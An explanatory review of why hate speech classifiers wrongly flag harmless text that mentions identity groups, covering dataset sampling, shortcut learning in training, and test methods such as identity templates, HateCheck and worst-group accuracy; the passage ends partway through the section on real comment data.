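# Reliance on identity terms in hate speech classifiers, and whether refinement removes it

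## What hate speech classifiers do, and how identity terms mislead them

A hate speech classifier estimates whether a piece of text is hate speech, meaning language that attacks people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic. Platforms and publishers use classifiers because they receive far more text than their staff could read, and AI developers use them to clean training data and to grade what their models write. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless sentences because those sentences mention a group, a mistake researchers have studied for about a decade. The best-known example is "I am a gay man". Identity terms, also called group identifiers, trigger this mistake. They are words such as "Muslim", "women" or "gay" that name a social group without insulting it. Slurs do not count as identity terms, since a slur is often a good reason to flag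 a text.

### From text to decision

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, illustrates the usual sequence with a blog post. The platform sends the post to the classifier, which returns a score of 0.74. Because the score is above the platform's threshold of 0.65, the platform deletes the post or passes it to a human moderator. The platform chooses the threshold, and if it had chosen 0.8, it would have let the post through with the same score.

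The score often can't be read as a probability, even though it looks like one. Researchers have most often used Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mix that no real forum resembles. Perspective also scores toxicity, which is broader than hate speech and covers any comment rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Abuse aimed at a referee, for example, can be toxic without being hateful. Much of the early evidence about identity terms concerns toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

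The simplest of the three kinds of classifier relevant here is the bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text, multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. This ignores most information about word order. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, kept some of it by also counting sequences of two and three words, but in such a model "black" still has its own weight, which is the same in every sentence.

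A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, can do better. Its developers first pre-train it to predict missing words in a very large body of unlabelled text, which teaches it how words generally combine. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of texts that people have labelled as hateful or not. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studies a version that places a special marker at the start of each text. The network's layers gather information from all the words into that marker, and a last layer turns the result into a score for "hate" and a score for "non-hate". The contribution of "black" can therefore depend on the words around it, although the design does not guarantee that it will.

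The newest option is to prompt a large language model. The developer writes an instruction that describes what counts as hate speech and asks the model to classify a post, without first training it on labelled examples. The model often returns only a label, so the platform has no threshold to adjust. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that such models had already replaced half of the human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the same report, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers in Meta's internal tests, but critics inside the company complained that they were blocking harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism.

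### Counting the errors

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless text and a false negative when it misses a hateful one. The table gives the counts for a bag-of-words model that Kennedy and colleagues tested on 1,586 posts from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. The counts are calculated from the precision and recall in their paper.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
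|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 211 (true positives) | 161 (false negatives) | 372 |
| Non-hateful posts | 125 (false positives) | 1,089 (true negatives) | 1,214 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (211 of 336, or 62.8%). Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags (211 of 372, or 56.7%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 59.6%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags (125 of 1,214, or 10.3%).

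All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) plots F1 against the threshold for various detectors. For some, F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds, while for two BERT-based detectors it dropped sharply outside a narrow band. A difference in F1 between two classifiers therefore partly reflects how well their thresholds were chosen.

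The figures also depend on how common hate is in the test set. On Gab, 23% of the test posts were hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators' labels on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and put the hateful share at 0.29%. If the bag-of-words model kept its recall and false positive rate on 100,000 such tweets, it would catch about 164 of the 290 hateful ones and raise more than 10,000 false alarms, for a precision below 2%. Tonneau and colleagues tested stronger classifiers on these tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, reached high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers were more useful for ranking. Human reviewers could start with the top 3.2% of scores, which included about half of the hateful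 tweets.

These numbers don't show which harmless texts the classifier flags. F1 would be 59.6% whether the 125 false positives in the table were a random mix of harmless posts or nearly all posts that mention Muslims.

### One word in two sentences

Kennedy and colleagues open their paper with two texts that a fine-tuned BERT model classified as hate speech. One, from the New York Times, says that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". The other, by an anonymous Gab user, says that "blacks will always be the most backward race in the world". Both contain the identity term "black" or its plural, but only the Gab post is hateful.

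The pair illustrates the problem but doesn't quite prove its cause, since the newspaper's sentence also contains "threatening" and "hatred", and either word might have raised the score. Changing only the identity in a sentence is more informative. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports such a test of Perspective. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" scored 3%.

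Detectors still flag harmless texts that mention identity terms. Becker and colleagues tested detectors on texts that language models had written, and found that nearly all of them did badly on the texts about gay people, with many false positives. One harmless text that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". That example is more reliable than the statistics, because another language model supplied most of the labels. Becker and colleagues also suspect that their choice of thresholds caused the problem, which vanished when they went back to the original study's results. Their count for Perspective (87 correct flags and 508 false ones) also exceeds the 486 texts that their design yields for any one identity group, though the category may pool several groups.

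### How the problem came to light

Davidson and colleagues trace the observation that false positives tend to contain words for race, gender and sexuality to studies from 2013, 2015 and 2017. The public heard of the problem in 2017, soon after Perspective launched. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" was rated among the least toxic phrases. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that comments containing such phrases were also likely to contain swear words, and that the model had learned the association.

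Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw gave the first systematic account of how identity terms mislead classifiers in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), which appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018. They examined a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or not. The model was a convolutional neural network, an older design that scans text for short, informative runs of words. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers looked for the reason in the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that treated the word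 as a sign of toxicity would usually have been right. The imbalance varied widely among the 51 identity terms on their list. "Homosexual" was four times as frequent in toxic comments as overall and "Muslim" twice as frequent, while "feminist" and "atheist" were equally frequent in both.

Such a link is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not a sound reason for the label elsewhere. The link becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions.

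To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text to the training data. For each over-represented term, they added passages containing it from Wikipedia articles until texts with the term were toxic about as often as texts in the whole dataset. They assumed the passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They balanced each range of text lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. In all, they added 4,620 passages. To test whether any extra data would have helped, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

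They measured the effect on artificial sentences by taking the gap between the false positive rate for sentences containing each term and the overall rate, then adding up the gaps for all the terms. The total fell 29%, from 74.13 for the original model to 52.94 for the rebalanced one. Adding random text did not produce this fall, since the control's total was 77.72. General performance barely dropped, with AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, going from 0.960 to 0.959. This is a good result for an intervention that takes so little effort, but 71% of the disparity remained, and they wrote that there was room for improvement.

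### Who bears the errors

A false positive harms the person who wrote the post. When a platform deletes posts that mention being gay or Muslim, it mostly silences people who are talking about being gay or Muslim, including those responding to abuse. If the classifier instead misses a hateful post, the harm falls on the people the post attacks. Davidson and colleagues observe that both errors may affect the same people, because a classifier can wrongly flag what members of a minority write and also miss the abuse directed at them.

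Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services from March to August 2024 and found that they often relied on words like "black" to predict hate. The services flagged too much counter-speech and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed hate expressed through insinuation. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit machine-written hate, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from classifiers that rely on vocabulary, although differences in how the datasets define hate must account for some of it.

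The harm a biased score does depends on how it is used, as Dixon and colleagues pointed out. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high makes the subject hard to discuss there. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. The harm is less visible when developers use a classifier to filter the text on which they train language models. The 2026 study of Perspective by Hartmann and colleagues describes how the filter removes harmless writing by and about the groups that identity terms name, so the resulting models have less of it to learn from.

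### Dialect is a different problem

Classifiers also flag African American English too often, and accounts of bias in moderation often treat this and reliance on identity terms as one problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compare two sentences that don't name a group. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an inoffensive equivalent in the dialect, at 95%. A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained labelled 46% of the inoffensive African American English tweets in one widely used collection as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

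The dialect errors come from the labels. Annotators who did not recognise the dialect had marked ordinary tweets as offensive, and the models reproduced their judgement. When Sap and colleagues told a new group of annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating for whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. With identity terms, the model can go wrong even if every training label is correct, because the training set contains too few harmless texts that use those terms. A remedy based on a list of identity terms would not help with "I saw his ass yesterday", because the sentence contains none of them.

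This confusion affects what people think a remedy achieves. Dawson (2020), in *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms*, a university news item about Kennedy and colleagues' work, cites the finding that models flag tweets by African Americans 1.5 times as often, and attributes it to oversensitivity to words like "black" and "gay". The figure matches one from Sap and colleagues, who compared tweets by the writer's race, regardless of what the tweets mentioned, and attribute the difference to dialect.

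Error rates can also differ between groups for other reasons. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. However, eight of the 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. Reliance on an identity term is a narrower problem, in which the term itself affects the prediction, with the context held fixed, in ways the task does not justify.

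That definition makes Dixon and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Their added passages lowered false positives on sentences with identity terms. The model may have begun to judge "gay" by its context, or it may have learned that the word is harmless in certain kinds of sentence while still treating it as a warning sign in others. The same doubt applies to every later method of refinement, meaning any further training or correction intended to remove an unwanted pattern from a classifier while keeping its accuracy. It is unclear whether the refined model has stopped using the shortcut or only scores better on a test.

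## How the shortcut is learned from training data

Dixon and colleagues traced the high scores for "gay" to an imbalance in their training data. Such imbalances come largely from how researchers collect posts, and ordinary training then encodes them in the model's weights.

### Finding enough hate to learn from

A classifier needs many hateful examples, but a random sample contains hardly any. Tonneau and colleagues measured a rate of 0.29% on Twitter, so a team would have to label about 345,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Their study used three annotators per tweet and took 1.6 million labels, which few research groups can afford.

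Most researchers therefore look where they expect to find hate. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text. The creators of 73 datasets searched for keywords or hashtags, those of 26 collected text from pages or forums likely to attract hate, and those of 25 collected posts by selected users. Some used several methods. These methods find much more hate than random sampling does. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025) reports that MetaHate, which merges 36 datasets, contains 1,226,202 social media comments, of which 20.64% are labelled hateful. That is about 70 times the share on Twitter, although the definitions of hate differ. The word "Black" appears frequently in the hateful comments.

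A corpus built by searching for hate includes hateful posts about Muslims but leaves out most of the recipes, holiday greetings and news items that also mention them, so "Muslim" appears mostly in hateful posts. The effect is strongest when the whole corpus comes from a hateful forum. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, give the example of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum where people of colour usually come up in hateful contexts.

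Searching also changes which groups appear as targets. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on existing academic datasets and on 240,000 random tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the random tweets. Much of that gap is due to the rarity of hate in a random sample, but the groups that academic datasets emphasise also differed from those Twitter users attacked most often.

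### What the search leaves in the corpus

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple text classifier on six widely used datasets. Three began as roughly random samples to which their creators added more abuse, and three came from targeted searches. The most popular of the six contained 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, many of them about whether women should commentate on football.

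To find the words most closely tied to abuse, Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ p(word and label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when a word and a label occur together much more often than they would by chance. In a nearly random Twitter dataset, the words with the highest PMI with the abusive label were swear words and insults. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the highest-ranked words included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues ran a classifier trained on that dataset on 500 random tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

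The same words had inflated the classifier's scores. Its F1 on the Waseem and Hovy data fell from 80.5% to 74.7% when the researchers removed just 25 topic words. On the other five datasets, its F1 was between 53% and 62%. Some of that loss must come from differences in platform and in the definition of abuse, so the football test is clearer evidence that sampling caused the problem.

Identity terms showed the same pattern. In another targeted dataset, 14.3% of posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

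Identity terms can be associated with the hateful label even in corpora collected without keyword searches. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, chose four English corpora whose creators had avoided searching by keyword or user. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and between 5% and 11% of each corpus was hateful. They computed the PMI of every token (a word or piece of a word) with the hateful label and averaged the results over the four platforms. The ten highest-ranked tokens included "white", "black", "jews", "women" and "jew". However, choosing Gab or Stormfront already selects for hate, and the top ten for Twitter alone contained no neutral identity terms. It included "trump", "people" and "rt", the mark of a retweet.

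Two annotators then sorted the 200 highest-ranked tokens into "authentic" artifacts, such as slurs and "kill", and "spurious" ones, which should not indicate hate. They also noted which tokens referred to minority identities. Both "Muslims" and "country" are spurious, for example, but only "Muslims" is identity-related. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 before the annotators discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards.

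Ramponi and Tonelli fine-tuned BERT on data from each of four platforms and tested each model on all four. In some runs they first deleted the spurious identity terms from the training text, a baseline Kennedy and colleagues also used. In others they masked the terms, replacing each with one special token that never appeared in the test data. The table gives the results for models trained on Twitter. The false positive rate (FPR) covers only harmless test posts that contain one of the identity terms.

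| Identity terms in the training text | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Gab | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | F1 68.8%, FPR 11.0% | F1 66.0%, FPR 41.7% | F1 67.7%, FPR 40.2% |
| Deleted | F1 67.7%, FPR 7.0% | F1 65.7%, FPR 28.0% | F1 67.0%, FPR 21.7% |
| Masked | F1 66.7%, FPR 5.4% | F1 65.1%, FPR 24.1% | F1 63.1%, FPR 11.6% |

The ordinary model looks acceptable on Twitter, but on the two other platforms it flags about 40% of the harmless posts that mention a listed group. Masking greatly lowers that rate, but it also lowers F1 in most pairings of training and test platform, although the F1 of 63.1% on Stormfront is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about three points over three runs. Deleting or masking the spurious tokens unrelated to identity gave mixed results.

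Zhang and colleagues later searched nine hate speech datasets automatically and found both kinds of artifact. More than 80 neutral identity words were strongly linked to the hateful label, many of them in more than one dataset. Sentence patterns such as "The wall should", from arguments about the US border, were usually specific to one dataset.

A corpus can contain a shortcut even if every post names a group. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) studies a dataset whose creators searched for tweets in which a group is the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". Since 57% of them were hateful, the presence of an identity term could not separate hateful tweets from the rest. Three simple classifiers reached F1 scores of 71% to 74% on this data but lost 15 to 21 points on tweets with more varied sentences.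 The change in target groups explained only part of the loss. The classifier that did best on the new tweets had an F1 of 59% overall and 65% when the hateful tweets concerned only groups covered in the training data.

### From word counts to a weight

An example with invented counts shows how a classifier turns such an imbalance into a score. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 posts, 800 of them hateful, and one identity term occurs in 200 posts.

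| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the term | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Posts without the term | 700 | 9,100 | 9,800 |
| All posts | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The odds that a post with the term is hateful are 100 to 100, or 1. For a post without the term they are 700 to 9,100, or 1/13, so the odds ratio is 13. In the real dataset where mentions of "Jew" were mostly abusive, the odds ratio is roughly 40 if each mention was in a separate post.

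Suppose a logistic model's only input is x, which is 1 if the post contains the term and 0 if it does not. Its score is 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx)), where training sets the baseline b and the weight w. With two parameters and two rates to match, the model can fit both rates exactly, which gives b = ln(1/13) = −2.56 and w = ln 13 = 2.56. Every post with the term gets a score of 50%, whatever else it contains, and every other post gets 7.1%.

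Training produces this weight because it minimises the average error, usually measured as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that ignored the term would give every post an 8% probability of being hateful, for a loss of 2.53 on each hateful post and 0.08 on each harmless one. Using the term changes the loss to 0.69 on each of the 200 posts that contain it. The total for the 100 harmless posts rises from 8 to 69, but the total for the 100 hateful ones falls from 253 to 69. The average therefore improves even though the model does much worse on every harmless mention of the group.

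Hateful examples are rare, so developers often give them more weight in training to keep the model from calling everything harmless. Both Chapagain et al. and Ramponi and Tonelli did so. This weighting raises the scores of posts with the identity term even further. If the two classes in the invented corpus carry equal total weight, each hateful post counts 11.5 times as much as a harmless one, and a post with the term scores 92% instead of 50%.

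Suppose a publisher runs the unweighted model on news text in which 1% of the sentences with the term are hateful. Of 1,000 such sentences, 990 are harmless, but the model gives all 1,000 a score of 50%. If the publisher flags everything that scores 50% or more, it gets 990 false positives and 10 correct flags. With any higher threshold, it misses all 10 hateful sentences, because the model gives them the same score as the harmless ones.

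Part of this error comes from the model's baseline, which is too high for news because news contains less hate of every kind. The publisher could correct the baseline, but that would leave the term's weight unchanged. In a model that also uses other words, a weight of 2.56 would raise a sentence's predicted probability of being hateful from 10% to 59% merely because it names the group.

The link may also hold in the news text. If 0.1% of the sentences without the term are hateful there, the odds ratio is still about 10. The term would still help to predict which sentences are hateful, even though almost every sentence containing it would be harmless.

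Changing only the group named in a sentence can change the score a trained classifier gives it. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, took 333 templates from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with the names of seven different groups. The models they tested tended to give higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to the same sentences about women and disabled people. The largest increase was 33.9 percentage points, for Black people, in a model whose developers had tried to reduce bias. This model missed much of the hate against several other groups, including women and disabled people, so Jin and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little about them.

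### Why the single word comes before its context

BERT can take context into account, but it tends to learn the single word first, and the invented corpus shows one reason. Gradient training changes each weight in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. In a logistic model, each post containing a word pushes that word's weight by the post's label (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless) minus its current score, and the total push is the sum over those posts. If every post currently scores 8%, each hateful post with the term adds 0.92 and each harmless one subtracts 0.08, for a total push of 84 across the corpus.

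Suppose a hostile phrase containing the term occurs in 10 posts, all of them hateful. The phrase is a far better sign of hate than the term alone, but the push on its weight is only 9.2 because it is rare. Once the term has raised the predicted probability of hate for those posts to 50%, the push on the phrase's weight drops to 5. The classifier therefore learns the shortcut sooner, and the shortcut slows its learning of the phrase.

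In neural networks, learning combinations of words is delayed further because it takes several layers to build them. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, analysed a simplified two-layer network that predicts a missing word. If all weights start at zero, the layer that links single context words to the missing word begins to learn at once, while the layer that combines context words does not change. In an experiment with three layers and artificial data, all the layers learned, one after another, and the network learned relations between two tokens before relations among three or four. Rende and colleagues also trained a small BERT-like network on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial texts, some of which preserved only simple relations between words and others more complex ones as well. Performance on the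 texts with only simple relations stopped improving after about 60 passes through the training data, but it continued to improve on the others.

That network was trained from scratch, whereas a hate speech classifier usually starts from a pre-trained model that already represents context. But the order of learning seems to be similar in fine-tuning. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) reports that language-understanding models pick up shortcuts within the first few training iterations and rely much more on frequent words than on rarer ones.

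*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses a simplified model of a neural network in which the shortcut dominates early training if βs(2α − 1) > βc. Here α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and βs and βc are the strengths of the shortcut and the sound feature. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples, it must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the sound feature to dominate. If it agrees in only half, it has no early advantage. The experiments used images, so the formula can't predict how a particular word will behave, but it shows why both the imbalance in the data and the simplicity of the cue matter.

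Researchers are less sure why networks learn in this order. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be more frequent. Either explanation would give much the same result for identity terms, since a single word is both simpler and more frequent than any phrase containing it.

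A classifier may keep the shortcut even after it learns to use context. In experiments on artificial data, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (*Complexity Matters*, 2024) found that networks kept the spurious feature even after they had fully learned the sound one. The networks could also learn both features at the same time, so a model early in training has not always learned the shortcut alone. The training algorithm may also affect whether the shortcut persists. In another artificial task, described in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent kept the spurious feature, while those trained with Adam, the kind of optimiser usually used for BERT, learned it early and then dropped it.

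### Necessary but not sufficient

A classifier would do better to ignore a word like "football", but it sometimes needs the identity term, because hate speech is by definition aimed at a group. Of the definitions that Wang and colleagues found in their survey, 60% specify the basis of the hate, such as the target's identity or group membership. In one HateCheck template, some group is said to "belong in a zoo". The sentence is hateful if the group is "Muslims" and harmless if it is "penguins", so nobody could label it without knowing which word was there.

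Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this distinction precise with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

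A feature's necessity and sufficiency both depend on the context, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. The less sufficient a feature is, the more spurious they consider it. Some spurious features, such as the name of a film's director in a review, are irrelevant to the label because they are not necessary either. Others are necessary, such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a review but does not determine it alone.

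Identity terms are usually of the second kind. The word "Muslims" is far from sufficient to make a sentence hateful, since most news reports that use it are not hateful, but removing it from a hateful sentence often removes the hate. An identity term is not always necessary, because a writer can attack a group with a slur, an insinuation or the word "they".

If another group, such as "Jews", replaces "Muslims" in the zoo sentence, the sentence is still hateful. Such a sentence has to name some group to be hateful, but which group it names is largely irrelevant. A sound classifier should therefore respond to the presence of a group and treat most groups alike.

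Joshi and colleagues tested how irrelevant and necessary features affect training, using a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had artificially linked to one label, and the necessary feature was the overlap in words between the two sentences. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then trained a model on examples with the feature and tested it on examples without it, and the reverse. Accuracy was about the same on examples with and without the exclamation marks, but it differed widely between examples with and without word overlap, because these called for different knowledge. Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, while erasing the exclamation marks hardly changed it.

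Joshi and colleagues did not test identity terms, so their results apply to hate speech only by analogy. The analogy fits Ramponi and Tonelli's observation that F1 usually fell when they hid the identity terms from the model. Their annotators had called these terms spurious because the terms should not indicate hate. As Joshi and colleagues use the word, a spurious term can still carry information that the classifier needs.

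This complicates two common ideas of how to fix the problem. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes the idea that the word alone should not predict the label from the idea that changing the word should not change the prediction. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither holds for necessary features. Even in a perfectly random sample, posts that mention Muslims will include more hate than posts about the weather, because hate needs a target. And a classifier that gave the same score after "penguins" replaced "Muslims" would be wrong about one of the two sentences.

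The classifier should use the identity term in context rather than ignore it. The term should raise the score when the rest of the sentence attacks the group, and have little effect when the sentence reports a holiday or a court case. This is harder to teach than ignoring the term, because the model needs examples of many combinations of term and context, including rare ones. Joshi and colleagues see the failure to learn rare combinations as the central problem with necessary features.

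It is also harder to test, because the tester has to change the context, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested the same model on two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but one did not follow from the other. The model was right on 94% of one set and 56% of the other, which required more grammatical knowledge.

Even the rule that groups should be interchangeable has exceptions. Wiegand and colleagues found that "Hollywood" was among the words most predictive of abuse in the dataset where "Jew" appeared mostly in abusive text, because of the old prejudice that Jews control the American media. The claim that Jews run Hollywood repeats that prejudice, so replacing "Jews" with "the Dutch" makes the claim odd rather than abusive.

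## Measuring the shortcut in a classifier's errors

An ordinary test set tends to hide the shortcut because it usually comes from the same collection as the training data. To expose the shortcut, researchers need many harmless texts that mention identity groups. They have written such texts from templates, taken them from a newspaper and picked them out of comment sections.

### Sentences from templates

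Dixon and colleagues generated the artificial sentences in their Identity Phrase Templates Test Set by inserting identity terms into templates. The harmless templates include "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and the toxic ones include "I hate all [identity]". They used 50 terms and produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, so each term appears in about 770 harmless sentences.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that because every identity term appears in the same templates, the term carries no information about the label. Using it as a shortcut therefore doesn't help a classifier here. If the classifier flags more harmless sentences about gay people than about Canadians, the term must be the reason.

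The usual summary of such errors is the false positive rate difference (FPRD), which Dixon and colleagues introduced under the name "false positive equality difference":

FPRD = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all identity terms t

FPR is the overall false positive rate, and FPR_t is the rate for texts that contain the term t. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of all harmless texts, 30% of those with "gay", 12% of those with "Muslim" and 6% of those with "women". The gaps are 20, 2 and 4 percentage points, so the FPRD, their sum, is 26. Because the gaps are absolute values, "women" adds 4 points even though its rate is below the overall rate, and low rates don't cancel high ones. The same calculation with false negative rates measures the gaps in how often the classifier misses hate speech.

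Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which a model's false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary test data.

Every sentence in the template set names a group, so the overall false positive rate is the average over the terms. If a classifier flagged 40% of the harmless sentences for each of the 50 terms, its FPRD would be zero, even if it flagged them only because they named a group. On templates, FPRD measures how much the false positive rate varies between terms, but it can't show whether the classifier treats the mention of any group as a sign of hate speech.

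### Harmless text from a newspaper

Kennedy and colleagues tested their models on real text, using 12,500 documents sampled from New York Times articles so that 25 group words were equally represented. They picked the words from the most heavily weighted features of a bag-of-words model trained on Gab posts. They assumed that none of the documents was hateful, except where an article quoted hate. For models trained on Stormfront, they used 10 of the words and 5,000 documents.

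Since the correct answer is always "not hateful", accuracy on this set is 100% minus the false positive rate. The bag-of-words model that wrongly flagged 10.3% of harmless Gab posts flagged 24.4% of the news documents, for an accuracy of 75.6%. Reliance on identity terms would explain the increase, because all of the news documents contain one and many Gab posts don't. But news reports also describe killings and persecution, which might raise the score by themselves. The set contains no comparable articles without identity terms to show how many the classifier would flag anyway.

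The set also contains no hate speech, so a classifier that never flags anything scores 100%. Kennedy and colleagues demonstrated the danger of this by deleting random subsets of the 25 words from the text. As they deleted more words, the model flagged fewer news documents but also became worse at detecting hate on Gab.

### Functional tests

In software engineering, a functional test checks one ability of a program with inputs whose correct output is clear. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to hate speech classifiers. The researchers chose 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it. Five annotators checked each case. If fewer than four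 agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 cases. Most of these come from templates that the researchers repeated for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, with 421 cases per group.

Two of the tests directly concern identity terms. One has 126 neutral statements such as "I live with two [identity]", and the other has 189 positive statements such as "I love [identity]". A BERT model fine-tuned on a popular collection of tweets classified only 20.6% of the neutral statements and 21.7% of the positive ones correctly. Perspective, as tested in December 2020, got 84.1% and 54.0% right. Perspective also got only 3.8% of sentences such as "No [identity] deserves to die" right, but those errors are weaker evidence of reliance on identity terms, because the phrase "deserves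 to die" could have caused them.

A classifier can have similar results for all groups and still miss most hate speech. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation product, had an accuracy between 23.0% and 27.6% on the template cases for every group. It classified all of the neutral and positive statements correctly but missed 91% of the hateful cases.

Röttger and colleagues warn that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power". Failing a test reveals a weakness, but passing it shows only that the classifier lacks that weakness. The two identity-term tests together have only 45 sentences per group, and the average HateCheck case is under nine words long. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them, but its cases are also short and artificial.

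The tests become less useful once developers train on similar sentences, which Röttger and colleagues suggest as a way to fix weaknesses. A model trained on hundreds of sentences like "I love immigrants" may pass without learning to handle the word "immigrants" in a long comment about border policy.

### The worst group in real comments

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers also recorded which identities the comment mentioned. The workers judged by meaning, so they could recognise "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, which a search for "gay" would miss.

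*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that meet data unlike their training data, includes a version of these comments called CivilComments-WILDS. It combines eight identities with two labels to form 16 groups, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. The score is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over (identity, label) of the accuracy on that group

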